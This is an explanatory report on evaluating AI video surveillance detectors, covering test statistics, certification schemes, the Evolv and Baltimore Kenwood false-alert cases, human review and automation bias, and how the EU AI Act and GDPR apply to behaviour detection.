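The explanation for the missing tests was a lack of time and staff. The committee found this understandable for crowd movements but less so for other events. It is a weak excuse for not testing closed zones, where one person can run a test in a few minutes. The published results are also hard to compare, because each operator chose its own indicators and the Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics.

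### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share p of harmless passes, where a pass is one person's path through the picture. The chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

upper limit = 3 ÷ n

If 300 passes produce no false alarms, the operator can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes, and more if any false alarms occur.

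| False alarms during the test | Passes needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

The operator should choose the row before the test begins, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes a bad detector more likely to be accepted. A test that allows no false alarms will often reject a good detector. A detector with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 passes without a false alarm. Its chance of being accepted rises to about 45% with 7,800 passes and three false alarms allowed.

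In a busy corridor, 3,000 people may walk past in a day, so this part of the test takes little time. But 3,000 passes on one sunny afternoon don't show how the system performs in rain or darkness. The calculation also assumes that the passes are independent, which they aren't if a single puddle sets off 50 alerts. The operator needs to spread the test over different hours, cameras and weather.

The same rule applies to missed events. If staff stage 30 events and the software catches them all, recall is probably above 90%. To show that it is above 95%, they need 60 events without a miss.

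### A test at the site

The steps below use the earlier example of a railway that watches 60 cameras for people on the tracks. The figures are invented.

#### Define the event and the pass mark

Staff first write down exactly what should raise an alert. At a station, this might be anyone with a foot beyond the platform edge for more than a second, except workers on that day's list. The definition has to settle awkward cases, such as a passenger sitting with their legs over the edge. Two people then label the same clips independently. If they often disagree, the definition is too vague to test the system against.

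The railway also sets its pass mark at this point. It might require a recall of at least 90% both by day and by night, and no more than one false alert per camera per week, or about nine a day across all 60 cameras. It needs both conditions because either is easy to meet alone. For example, software that never raises an alert would meet the limit on false alerts.

#### Run the software silently beside observers

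For the next few weeks, the software records its alerts without showing them to the control room, while observers watch the same feeds and keep their own log. If they could see the alerts, they would look where the software had flagged something and find little that it had missed. Their shifts should be short, since attention fades quickly in front of monitors. They call security whenever they see somebody in danger. A colleague in another room can watch the hidden alerts so that nobody ignores a real emergency during the test.

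Observers also miss people, so each log can be used to check the other. Suppose the observers record 40 people on the tracks and the software records 30, with 24 people in both logs. The software detected 24 of the observers' 40, a recall of about 60%, and the observers detected 24 of the software's 30, or 80%. These estimates are too high if the same people are hard for both to detect, which is likely in the dark or in a crowd.

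#### Label a sample of the footage without alerts

No railway can have people watch all its footage, so staff also label a random sample of the clips that raised no alert. This works well for common events such as crowding but is nearly useless on its own for rare ones. If reviewers label 3,000 ten-second clips and find no missed event, up to 0.1% of all such clips could still contain one. For the 300 cameras in the earlier example, that could mean up to about 2,600 missed events a day.

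It helps to sample more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose the software raises 90 correct alerts in a month and raises no alert on 100,000 clips, 2,000 of which scored close to the threshold. Reviewers label 500 of the 2,000 and find 5 missed events, which suggests 20 in all. They label 1,000 of the other 98,000 clips and find none. The best estimate of recall is 90 ÷ 110, or 82%. But finding no missed events in 1,000 clips is still consistent with as many as 294 among the 98,000, which would put recall at only 22%.

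Privacy rules can also make auditing harder. RATP kept the video from its trial for 24 hours and the server logs for a year, according to the Comité d'évaluation. An auditor would have had to select and label each sample within a day, or get permission to keep a few hundred clips for longer. The short limit protects passengers, so keeping a small, locked sample with its own deletion date seems better than keeping all the footage.

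#### Stage the event

Staging rare events gives the best evidence of how well a system detects them, because the testers know when each one happened. For example, staff can step onto the tracks when no trains are running, at times and places that the operators don't know in advance. Each condition that matters needs about 30 of these entries, so testing day, night, rain and a crowded platform would take about 120. The results for each condition should be reported separately so that a good average doesn't hide a bad result at night.

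Staged entries probably make the software look somewhat better than it is, since employees in work clothes may be easier to detect than somebody crouching between two carriages. The problem is worse for fights and falls, because people are more careful when they act them out than when they really happen. A failed staged test is therefore more informative than a passed one.

#### Fix the threshold, then count

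Staff choose the settings in one period and test the system in a later one, without changing the threshold in between. If they adjust it after seeing the test results, the score partly reflects their knowledge of those results. At SNCF, a much smaller share of alerts was false in use than during set-up, so a test that combined the two periods would have given the wrong share for both.

The results need separate totals for useful alerts, correct but useless alerts, and false alerts, along with the rule for merging repeated alerts. Without these, a supplier can count every alert about a cleaner in a closed zone as a success, while a critic can count the same alerts as errors.

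#### Test again after a change

A test result holds only for the software version, camera position and weather at the time. This is a serious problem for large networks. During the Olympic and Paralympic period, RATP changed its selection of 250 to 300 cameras every two or three days and used 830 in total. It had ten days to adjust the system before the Olympics and none before the Paralympics.

An operator can't stage 120 entries in front of each of 830 cameras, but it could group the cameras by height, lighting and type of place, test some from each group thoroughly, and stage a few entries at each of the others. After a software update, it can replay the recordings of these tests, which it can keep longer than other footage because they show only employees who agreed to take part. It needs to stage new entries when it moves a camera or the season changes. Staging one entry a day would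 also show whether the system has stopped working, which happened at Willesden Green and went unnoticed at first.

### Comparing groups without collecting more sensitive data

A comparison between groups needs far more passes than most people would expect. To detect a difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of passes in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

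The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist.

| False-positive rates in the two groups | Passes needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |
| 1.5% and 1% | 7,700 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 4% and 1% | 420 |

A test with 200 people from each group would probably not reveal that a detector wrongly flags one group twice as often as the other, so a finding of no bias means little unless the operator also says how many passes it examined.

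Passers-by alone rarely provide enough data on small groups. If wheelchair users make up 0.2% of the people in a station, recording 2,300 passes by them would also mean recording more than a million passes by others. Because that comparison group is so large, about 1,500 passes by wheelchair users would be enough, but getting them would still mean counting about 770,000 people.

#### Volunteers

An operator can avoid guessing the ethnicity or disability of strangers by asking volunteers to walk or roll past the cameras and to say which groups they belong to. The volunteers can include wheelchair users, people on crutches, people with different skin tones and people in loose clothing. They can take the same route at the same time of day as a comparison group.

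The same volunteer passing 100 times does not count as 100 people, because a detector that misjudges someone's gait once will probably do so again. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of passes by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of passes per person and r measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 to 1. If 23 volunteers pass 100 times each and r is 0.05, their 2,300 passes are worth only about 390. That is too few to find a doubling from 1% to 2%, but nearly enough for a fourfold difference. More volunteers with fewer passes each would give a better test.

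#### Tallies of what is visible

Reviewers can also count visible situations, such as sitting on the floor or pushing a trolley, and keep only the totals. Suppose a sample of footage suggests that 2,000 seated people and 200,000 walking people appear in a month. If 30 false alerts for abandoned objects show a seated person and 20 show a walking person, the false alert rate is 1.5% for seated people and 0.01% for walking people. The tally contains no faces, names or guesses about who is homeless, but it would reveal the error that the French trial did not count.

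This method works better for posture and equipment than for ethnicity, which a reviewer would have to infer from appearance. Volunteers are better for testing ethnicity. An operator can also compare false alerts per 1,000 passers-by between stations, alongside published census figures, though a station's passengers may not resemble the people who live nearby.

#### Checking the background

Some checks need no information about people. Abdulaziz and colleagues drew boxes around the events in three public datasets so auditors can see whether a model gives high scores to the event or to the background. Staff could do a simpler version on site by running the model on footage of each camera's scene when it is empty. If one empty street scores much higher than another, something about the place or the camera is raising the score, and everyone who walks there will be closer to triggering an alert.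 This check can point to unfairness between neighbourhoods, but it can't rule out unfairness between people on the same street.

### When the alert is a sentence

Software that describes events in words can make another kind of error, in which it correctly reports that something happened but adds a punch or a weapon that isn't in the video. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) presents a method for counting these errors in footage from police body-worn cameras.

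Each system they tested lists events from 16 types, such as handcuffing or the use of a Taser, with a start and end time for each. A separate AI model then watches the recording and judges whether it supports each listed event. The main measure is

unsupported rate = unsupported events ÷ all events the system reported

A system could lower this rate by reporting only the most obvious events, so Mustafa and Husain read it together with F1, which combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. An event counts as found if the system gets its type right and the reported and actual times overlap enough.

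| System | Unsupported events | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own pipeline | 13.6% | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 52.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 49.7 |

Even with the best pipeline, about one in seven reported events had no support in the recording. All four systems did worst on recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, where the best F1 was 49.7. Mustafa and Husain conclude that a person should check every output before it enters a police record.

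The test set has only 27 published recordings, which total 118 minutes and include many high-profile incidents, so the gap between the first two systems is too small to mean much. Human reviewers checked the judging model on 100 events and disagreed with it on four. It accepted one of the 25 events that they considered unsupported, but with so few examples, the true rate at which it accepts unsupported events could be as high as about 20%.

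The method can be used on fixed cameras, but the figures do not apply to them, because they usually record no sound and film from further away. A control room could draw a random sample of written alerts each month and have someone mark every claim that the video does not support. That person could also check for differences between groups, which Mustafa and Husain did not do. They left out labels for race, gender and age to protect privacy, and they warn that finding no disparity in their data isn't evidence that there is none.

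### What existing schemes certify

#### i-LIDS

The British government began releasing the Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) in 2006 as a standard test for video analytics. *The i-LIDS User Guide* (Home Office, 2011) describes scenarios such as people between two security fences, bags left on an underground platform and vehicles parked for more than a minute in a marked zone. People acted out many of the events. Developers received two sets of footage, and the Home Office kept a third set, of about 24 hours per scenario, for its own tests.

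A system had ten seconds to raise an alarm after an event began. Any later alarm counted as false, although the testers recorded at most one false alarm every five seconds. The final score was

F1 = (1 + α) × recall × precision ÷ (recall + α × precision)

A higher α gives more weight to recall. In the guide's example for live alerts, α is 0.55, recall is 40% and precision is 80%, which gives a score of 0.59. Swapping recall and precision would lower the score to 0.49, so this setting favours a detector that misses more events but raises fewer false alarms. A system that only decides what to record gets a higher α, because false alarms do less harm.

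The Home Office's i-LIDS test was better than most published benchmarks because it scored alarms instead of frames and used footage that developers had never seen. But manufacturers could tune their product to each camera view in the test. A pass therefore showed that one version of the product could detect acted events in views it had been tuned to. Precision also depended on how many events the Home Office had staged. The pass marks were secret, so buyers could not tell from the i-LIDS logo on a brochure how many intruders the product might miss.

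The Home Office stopped distributing the i-LIDS footage in November 2014, according to *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*, a government guidance page, since withdrawn. The test house BRE continued to offer evaluations, but its *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme* now states that the programme has shut down and that the National Protective Security Authority would consult on a replacement until April 2025. Sales material may still cite an old i-LIDS pass, but that pass applies to software that predates most of the methods now on sale.

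#### NIST's activity-detection evaluations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a series of evaluations called Activities in Extended Video (ActEV) in 2018. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on footage withheld from them, which shows activities such as abandoning a package. NIST has kept separate rankings for places the developers had seen in training footage and places they had not, which is useful to a buyer whose site will be new to the software.

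One measure in NIST's evaluation is the share of events missed when false alarms take up 2% of the time. For a camera that runs all day, that is 29 minutes of false alarms for each type of activity. This rate is reasonable for comparing research systems but far too high for a control room with hundreds of feeds. NIST ranks the entries but does not certify any as fit for use.

#### IEC 62676-6

The newest scheme is the international standard IEC 62676-6, *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (February 2026). It sets out how to test and grade software that analyses live video, including tests for intrusion, wrong-way movement, crowd density, loitering and unattended objects. Its difficulty levels account for night, poor light, shaking cameras and partly hidden subjects, which all resemble causes of error in the French trial.

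BSI (2026), which publishes the British edition, separates core capabilities, such as detecting that an object has stopped, from complex ones that combine several of these. The complex ones include detecting a person who is down, detecting fire, and even identifying the owner of an abandoned bag, whom the French software was not allowed to look for. A high grade for loitering would show that a device can find people who wait, but not whether a railway is allowed to look for them or should.

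National standards bodies in Europe have until 30 April 2027 to adopt the standard, according to the Slovenian standards body SIST (2026). A common grade will help buyers compare products, and a town could require a minimum grade in its contract. The town would still have to test the chosen product on its own cameras.

#### The SAFETY Act

The US SAFETY Act of 2002 mainly protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology from lawsuits, because Congress wanted companies to sell it without fearing that one failure would ruin them. The Department of Homeland Security can grant a product "designation", which limits the seller's liability after an act of terrorism, or "certification", which adds a stronger legal defence. The department considers evidence that the product works, but it does not test each installation or publish an error rate for buyers.

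ZeroEyes, which sells gun detection software to schools, advertises its SAFETY Act designation. The immediate effect of the designation is to protect the company, but a school might mistake it for proof that the software will recognise a gun in its own corridors.

### Evolv and the cost of unsupported claims

Evolv Technologies, which sells a walk-through weapons scanner, also advertised a SAFETY Act designation. The scanner uses electromagnetic sensors rather than video anomaly detection, but the case shows what can happen when buyers rely on a seller's claims about its product's accuracy.

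In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of making false or unsupported claims that its scanner detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. More than 800 schools used the scanner. According to the complaint, the scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and a student was stabbed with it. Staff then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

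Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The settlement bars the company from making unsupported claims about its products' accuracy and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC did not set a minimum accuracy, so the settlement still allows Evolv to sell a poor detector if it describes the detector honestly.

Simple tests might have exposed the problem earlier. BBC News reported in 2022 on the full version of an independent test in which the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. With such a small sample, the true miss rate could have been anywhere from about 25% to 60%, but the result still refuted a claim to detect every weapon. A school needs thousands of passes to show that a false-alarm rate is very low, but it may need only a few staged attempts in an afternoon to show that a sweeping claim is false.

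### Unannounced audits

These tests measure whether the software works, so a system can pass all of them while its owner uses it for something forbidden. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a proposal to counter such misuse by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan. It is meant for streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously.

Each town would run its own AI behind a firewall controlled by an independent body, the Recorder. Before any result leaves the system, the operator must declare which cameras it used, what period the result covers and what it is for. The Recorder checks the declaration against the rules and enters its decision in a log that is hard to alter. The Recorder never sees the video, which protects residents but means it can't tell whether a declaration is true. An operator could claim to be looking for a missing child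 and then use the result for something else.

Unannounced audits are supposed to catch this by comparing the declaration with what the operator actually released. Violators could face administrative penalties, prosecution and public exposure. Fujii does not propose a fixed number of audits. His condition is that misuse should not pay:

chance of being caught × penalty > benefit of the misuse

If auditors check 2% of releases and recognise every false declaration among them, the penalty must be more than 50 times the benefit to deter lying. This may deter an officer who wants to look up a former partner and would lose their job. It is less likely to deter a city government that wants to watch its opponents and would pay any fine with public money.

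Zorz points out other gaps in Fujii's scheme. A result that bypasses the firewall leaves no record, the Recorder may grow too close to the operators, and the system will enforce the rules even if they discriminate. Fujii suggests a judicial institution as the Recorder, or a body between the courts and the administration, but does not name an existing one.

For anomaly detection, an audit of this kind would be most useful if it covered the settings. SNCF logs every action in the software, partly so that auditors can check how staff use it. An outside auditor could compare each zone, limit and text prompt with the approved list. There are few enough settings to check them all, so the auditor would not have to rely on a sample. The operator must not be able to alter the log, because somebody can lower a crowd limit for one demonstration and restore it an hour later.

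Fujii also wants to measure whether people change their behaviour because of the cameras. He counts residents as accepting a system only if they say they accept it, explain that it has helped them or done them no harm, and have not changed their routes, speech or attendance at gatherings. His own earlier experiment, with 11 cameras on streetlights and a notice to 2,218 households, did not meet this standard because it found that residents' opinions were positive but did not measure their behaviour. In the French committee's survey, most passengers reported that knowing about the software had not affected their journeys. This is somewhat reassuring about metro trips, but it does not show whether the same people would still join a protest in front of the cameras.

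## Does human review catch the errors?

Human review removes most false alerts, but it fails if someone acts on an alert that reviewers have already dismissed. At a high school near Baltimore in October 2025, reviewers cancelled a false gun alert within about two minutes. Police still arrived 17 minutes later, pointed guns at a group of students and handcuffed a 16-year-old. The case matters beyond that school because sellers and governments usually answer worries about false alerts by saying that a person makes the decision.

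### Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's public schools have used software from Omnilert since 2023 to look for guns in footage from their existing cameras. Trained staff in the district's safety office check each alert and either cancel or validate it. They are supposed to call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts, but only for information. This description and the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025).

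| Time on 20 October 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's software sent an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a school safety facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because school hours were over |
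| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The student, Taki Allen, had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice and had put the empty bag in his pocket. *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* (Griffin, 2025) gives his account of what followed. Officers aimed their guns at him, told him to get on the ground, handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him, but found only the bag.

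#### Where the message failed

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the alert and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, 15 people received it, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the alert as a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. A second text cancelled the alert, but a person zooming in on a phone can miss a new message. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

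The alert also became more alarming as people passed it on. The software had flagged a possible gun, and three reviewers had decided that it wasn't a gun, but the officers who drove to the school were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". One of the reviewers and nine others on the list of recipients were from the police department, yet nobody stopped the call.

The inspector general could not confirm that staff had learned the procedure. The school system told investigators that principals had received in-person training before the software went live, but it had no attendance records.

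#### Did the review work?

Omnilert says human review caught the error. WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company apologised to the students but said trained staff had cancelled the alert within about two minutes. The company says its software sends anything that could be a firearm to people for review, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that the district's superintendent also defended the system in the week of the incident.

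Omnilert is right that the reviewers judged the image correctly, but the alert went to a dozen other people before the reviewers decided, and any of them could call the police. Even if each of the 12 overlooked a cancellation and called the police only once in 10,000 cancelled alerts, 1,000 such alerts would lead to about one mistaken call. The district has had thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to law enforcement.

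The inspector general also concluded that the software had shown no bias, because it analyzes a moving object and not a person's race or gender. Its errors could still affect some groups of students more than others. Allen is Black, and his grandfather asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which can't be determined by examining the software.

In November 2026, Allen and three other current and former students sued the schools, the police and Omnilert for negligence, false arrest, false imprisonment and unreasonable search and seizure. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their claim that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols" against false alerts. The district did have a protocol, so the stronger complaint may be that nothing in the system forced anyone to follow it.

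### When reviewers let a false alert through

A second false alarm disrupted Parkville High School, in the same district, in November 2025. Hoodline's *False alarm at Parkville High School questions AI security* (2025) reports that staff moved students while police searched and then gave the all-clear. Under the district's protocol, police should come only after a reviewer validates an alert, so either a reviewer validated a false alert or somebody bypassed the reviewers again.

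In December 2025, the Washington Post reported that a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, had gone into lockdown because a student in a military costume was holding a clarinet like a rifle. The school used ZeroEyes, whose staff check each image before alerting a client, and they passed this one on. The company did not consider it an error. It said that schools ask it to forward an alert if there is any doubt.

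That policy is understandable when the alternative could be a shooting, but it means reviewers can do little to protect people from false alerts. Real guns are so rare that even good reviewers would send armed police out mostly for nothing. Suppose a district gets 1,000 alerts, two of them for real guns. Reviewers who recognise both guns and wrongly forward only 1% of the other 998 would send the police out about 12 times, ten of them for nothing. If they instead forward every doubtful alert, and 10% of the false alerts look doubtful, the police would go out for nothing about 100 times.

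### Accepting too much and ignoring too much

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine more than its record justifies. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had students monitor instruments during a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

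The first result may matter more in a control room. If operators stop patrolling the screens because they expect the software to flag anything important, they will miss events they would once have noticed. Police managers in Cannes came to a similar view from experience, telling the Comité d'évaluation that a control room should not automate everything and should have officers make frequent checks of their own.

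Alert fatigue is the opposite failure, in which people ignore alerts or dismiss them without checking them properly. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine, depending on the group. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were genuine. This saves effort, but a student who responds to only a quarter of the alarms will miss many genuine ones unless something else helps distinguish them from false ones.

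Security staff have more to lose than students by ignoring an alarm, but they also do worse when the thing they are looking for is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search pictures of cluttered bags for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. In 2013, Wolfe and another team tested 125 newly trained airport screeners in the United States, who also found a smaller share of threats when threats were rare. The screeners improved after a practice session with immediate feedback in which half of the bags contained a threat.

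An operator who reviews alerts has a similar task, because almost none of the alerts need action. At the average alarm rate during the Cannes film festival, the one officer on the nine-hour night shift would have faced more than 1,000 alarms. Officers never dealt with nearly a third of the alarms raised during the festival. The town's staff, who also had to keep a register by hand, called the arrangement "décourageant" (discouraging).

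Automation bias and alert fatigue call for opposite warnings to staff. Telling them to trust the software less may reduce the bias but make them dismiss more real events. Fewer false alerts would help with fatigue, but people tend to check a machine less carefully once it is nearly always right.

### Review in the French trial

#### Training

French operators quickly learned to use the software. RATP's course lasted about an hour, with some extra teaching on data protection. Paris police officers had two hours of training on settings and record-keeping. They had no specific course on ethics or civil liberties, which the police said were part of every officer's basic training. SNCF gave its staff three two-hour modules, including one on ethics that the law did not require. In Cannes, the supplier ran a one-day session for each event.

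The Comité d'évaluation explains that the technical training was short because the software was easy to learn. That is a fair reason for a short lesson on how to operate it, but learning when it fails takes longer. An hour leaves little time to practise, as the airport screeners did, on alerts with known answers.

#### Checks in pairs

RATP had the most thorough review process. Operators checked each doubtful alert on neighbouring cameras. Two people always reviewed these cases together, and they could consult the security control room. The screening room forwarded only 7 of 472 correct alerts at the Paralympics, after forwarding 14 at the Olympics.

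These figures show that the control room was spared a great deal of work, but nobody reported an independent check of whether any of the dismissed alerts deserved a response.

Adding a second reviewer reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Which kind it reduces depends on whose decision is final. In this invented example, each reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of false alerts and wrongly dismisses 5% of real events, and their mistakes are independent.

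| Rule | False alerts accepted | Real events dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 5% |
| Both must accept the alert | 1% | 9.75% |
| Either can accept the alert | 19% | 0.25% |

Baltimore County intended a strict rule that only the safety office could call the police. In practice, anyone who received the alert could override its cancellation by making a phone call, which made the county's rule the loosest one.

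Two people looking at the same blurred image will often make the same mistake, so adding a reviewer helps less than the table suggests. Another camera angle can therefore help more than another reviewer.

#### Should the software show what it saw?

The French software did not mark the cause of an alert on the screen. RATP wanted it to, but SNCF feared that a mark would influence operators, and the police in Cannes wanted officers to search the image actively. SNCF's own video operators, however, told the Comité d'évaluation that finding the cause of an alert was not always easy, even with other cameras to help.

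Some evidence supports SNCF's fear, though it comes from medicine. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues (2004) gave 20 specialists 60 sets of breast X-rays along with a computer program's marks, and gave the same X-rays without the marks to 19 others. The group with the marks found fewer cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers the program had failed to mark correctly. The researchers deliberately chose many cases the program got wrong, so the test exaggerates how often this would happen.

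People can also miss something obvious while looking for something else. Erika Näsholm and colleagues (2014) had 84 infantry soldiers and 87 civilians watch security footage in which something unexpected appeared. Two-thirds failed to notice it, and the soldiers' experience did not help them. A box drawn around a suitcase might similarly cause an operator to miss a man lying behind it.

Without a mark, however, an operator may waste a minute searching the image for what turns out to be a puddle, or dismiss an alert because they missed a real intruder. The software could let operators examine the image first, then show the mark when they ask for it or record a judgement. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs of this kind with 199 people who used an AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Making people think before they saw or accepted the AI's advice reduced their reliance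 on wrong advice, but they liked the most effective designs least. A control room would have to test whether the delay is acceptable in an emergency.

### What makes review effective

Reviewers first need enough time. Managers can estimate how much by multiplying the number of alerts by the minutes each one takes. RATP had about 104 alerts a day during the Olympics, which would take one person three and a half hours at two minutes each. At the Cannes festival, even one minute per alarm would have kept two officers busy around the clock. Cannes made more progress by raising its thresholds and choosing better cameras, though adding staff is also an option.

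Operators also need the authority to dismiss an alert and to mute a camera that keeps raising false ones. SNCF's operators could not switch off a camera's alerts themselves, even after repeated false alerts, and asked to be able to. Muting a camera would reduce fatigue but create a blind spot, so each mute should expire automatically and leave a record.

A dismissal has to reach everyone who saw the alert. After Kenwood, the district promised reminders in its annual training and told administrators to contact the head of school safety directly. The inspector general also recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The app and a shorter recipient list seem more useful than reminders, because they don't depend on a principal remembering a procedure under stress.

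The district could go further and send nothing to principals until the reviewers decide. At Kenwood this would have delayed the alert by about two minutes, which is a long time in a real shooting. Alternatively, it could keep the early warning but have the link show a large "cancelled" notice instead of the picture once reviewers cancel an alert, and require police dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers. That check would probably have stopped the Kenwood response even after the principal's call.

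Records of dismissed alerts show how well reviewers judge them. Paris police officers had to type each alert into a spreadsheet because the software could not produce the log that the law required. Typing entries by hand encourages short and incomplete records. A useful record contains the image, the time, the decision and the reason. Someone else can check a random sample of the dismissals without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

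Managers can also test reviewers by mixing in alerts with known answers. Airports already do this by inserting pictures of threats into X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. Control rooms could do the same by staging entries into a closed zone, which would also make genuine events more familiar to reviewers. Staff must be able to cancel a test before anyone sends a patrol.

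### What review cannot repair

Reviewers see only the events that raise an alert, so they cannot catch the ones the software misses. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate, then himself. The school had Omnilert's software, but it did not detect his gun, so reviewers had no alert to check. Officials attributed the miss to his position in relation to the cameras.

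Reviewers also start with the people the software has flagged. Suppose the software wrongly flags 2% of one group and 1% of another, and reviewers dismiss nine out of ten false alerts from both. False alerts that lead to action fall to 0.2% and 0.1%, but the first group's rate is still twice as high. The gap grows if reviewers are more suspicious of that group, as human camera operators have often been.

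## What does the law allow, and who checks?

In the European Union, data protection law covers behaviour detection even when the software identifies nobody, because people are visible in the footage. Most of the stricter rules for face recognition do not apply to behaviour detection. France's special law for the technology now runs until the end of 2030. British police rely on general laws, and American courts have yet to decide whether the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches, applies to video analytics.

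### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on those it classes as high-risk, and leaves most of the rest alone. It does not mention anomaly detection. A detector's legal position therefore depends on what it infers about people, who uses it, and where.

#### The bans

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Four of them come close to behaviour detection.

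| Banned practice | Probably banned | Probably allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as a search for a missing person | Picking out people in a crowd by face or gait | An alert that somebody has entered a closed zone |
| Using biometric data to infer race, religion or political opinions | An alarm for members of an ethnic group | Counting the people in a square |
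| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | A school camera that reports which pupils are bored | The same camera in a railway station |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | A score that marks a passer-by as a future thief because of their profile | An alert about a fight in progress |

The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025, though they do not bind the courts. The guidelines treat crime forecasts about places as generally outside the fourth ban. Police could therefore probably use software that predicts where a riot will start, as long as it does not assess individuals.

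The second ban exempts labelling or filtering lawfully obtained biometric data, including in police work. An ethnicity alarm on live video looks much more like the banned practice than like sorting a collection of images, but a police force could argue that the exception covers it.

#### The high-risk list

The high-risk list includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Detecting an obvious gesture does not count unless the software uses it to infer an emotion. The Commission's guidelines likewise distinguish noting that someone is smiling from concluding that they are happy.

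This makes the name of an alert legally important. In the London trial, the software treated raised arms as a sign of aggression. Under the AI Act, a supplier could argue that an alert called "raised arm" only reports a gesture, while an alert called "aggression" looks more like emotion recognition. The same model could produce either alert, and a guard could respond to the passenger in the same way.

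The list also covers some police uses, including software that assesses a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime and software that assesses their risk of committing one. The Comité d'évaluation considered these two uses and concluded that the French trial software was probably not high-risk, reasoning that it did not recognise faces and only improved the result of work a person had already done.

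The second reason is weak because the software alerts operators to feeds that nobody may have been watching, so there is often no earlier human work to improve. A better argument is that an alert about a closed zone or a crowd does not assess anyone's risk of offending, so it would not be on the list in the first place. That argument would not apply to police software that rated passers-by as likely thieves.

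Other entries depend on the setting:

- **Migration.** The list covers software that authorities use to detect people in the context of migration, asylum or border control. This could include behaviour analysis in the Greek camps, even without identification.
- **Work.** It covers software meant to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A track alarm that happens to flag maintenance staff has a different purpose.
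- **Schools.** It covers the detection of cheating in tests, but has no entry for gun detection in a corridor.

#### When the duties apply

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs, and make human oversight possible. For most of these systems, public bodies that use them must also assess the effects on people's rights. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list.

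If a public authority already uses a high-risk system on that date, the authority and the supplier have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes the system's design. Even if the French software counted as high-risk, the duties might therefore apply to the police for only the last five months of the trial, which ends in December 2030.

### Is a body movement biometric data?

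The answer could decide whether the French trial is legal at all, because the law that authorised it bans the use of biometric data.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data as data that come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, used much the same definition in its 2023 decision on the trial.

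The Comité d'évaluation found that the trial software complied with the ban. The software used no face recognition, and none of the permitted events involved collecting data on gait, emotions or body temperature. The committee also asked whether detecting a silhouette was acceptable if operators could then follow the person by eye from camera to camera. It acknowledged that this is disputed but accepted the practice as lawful for the time being.

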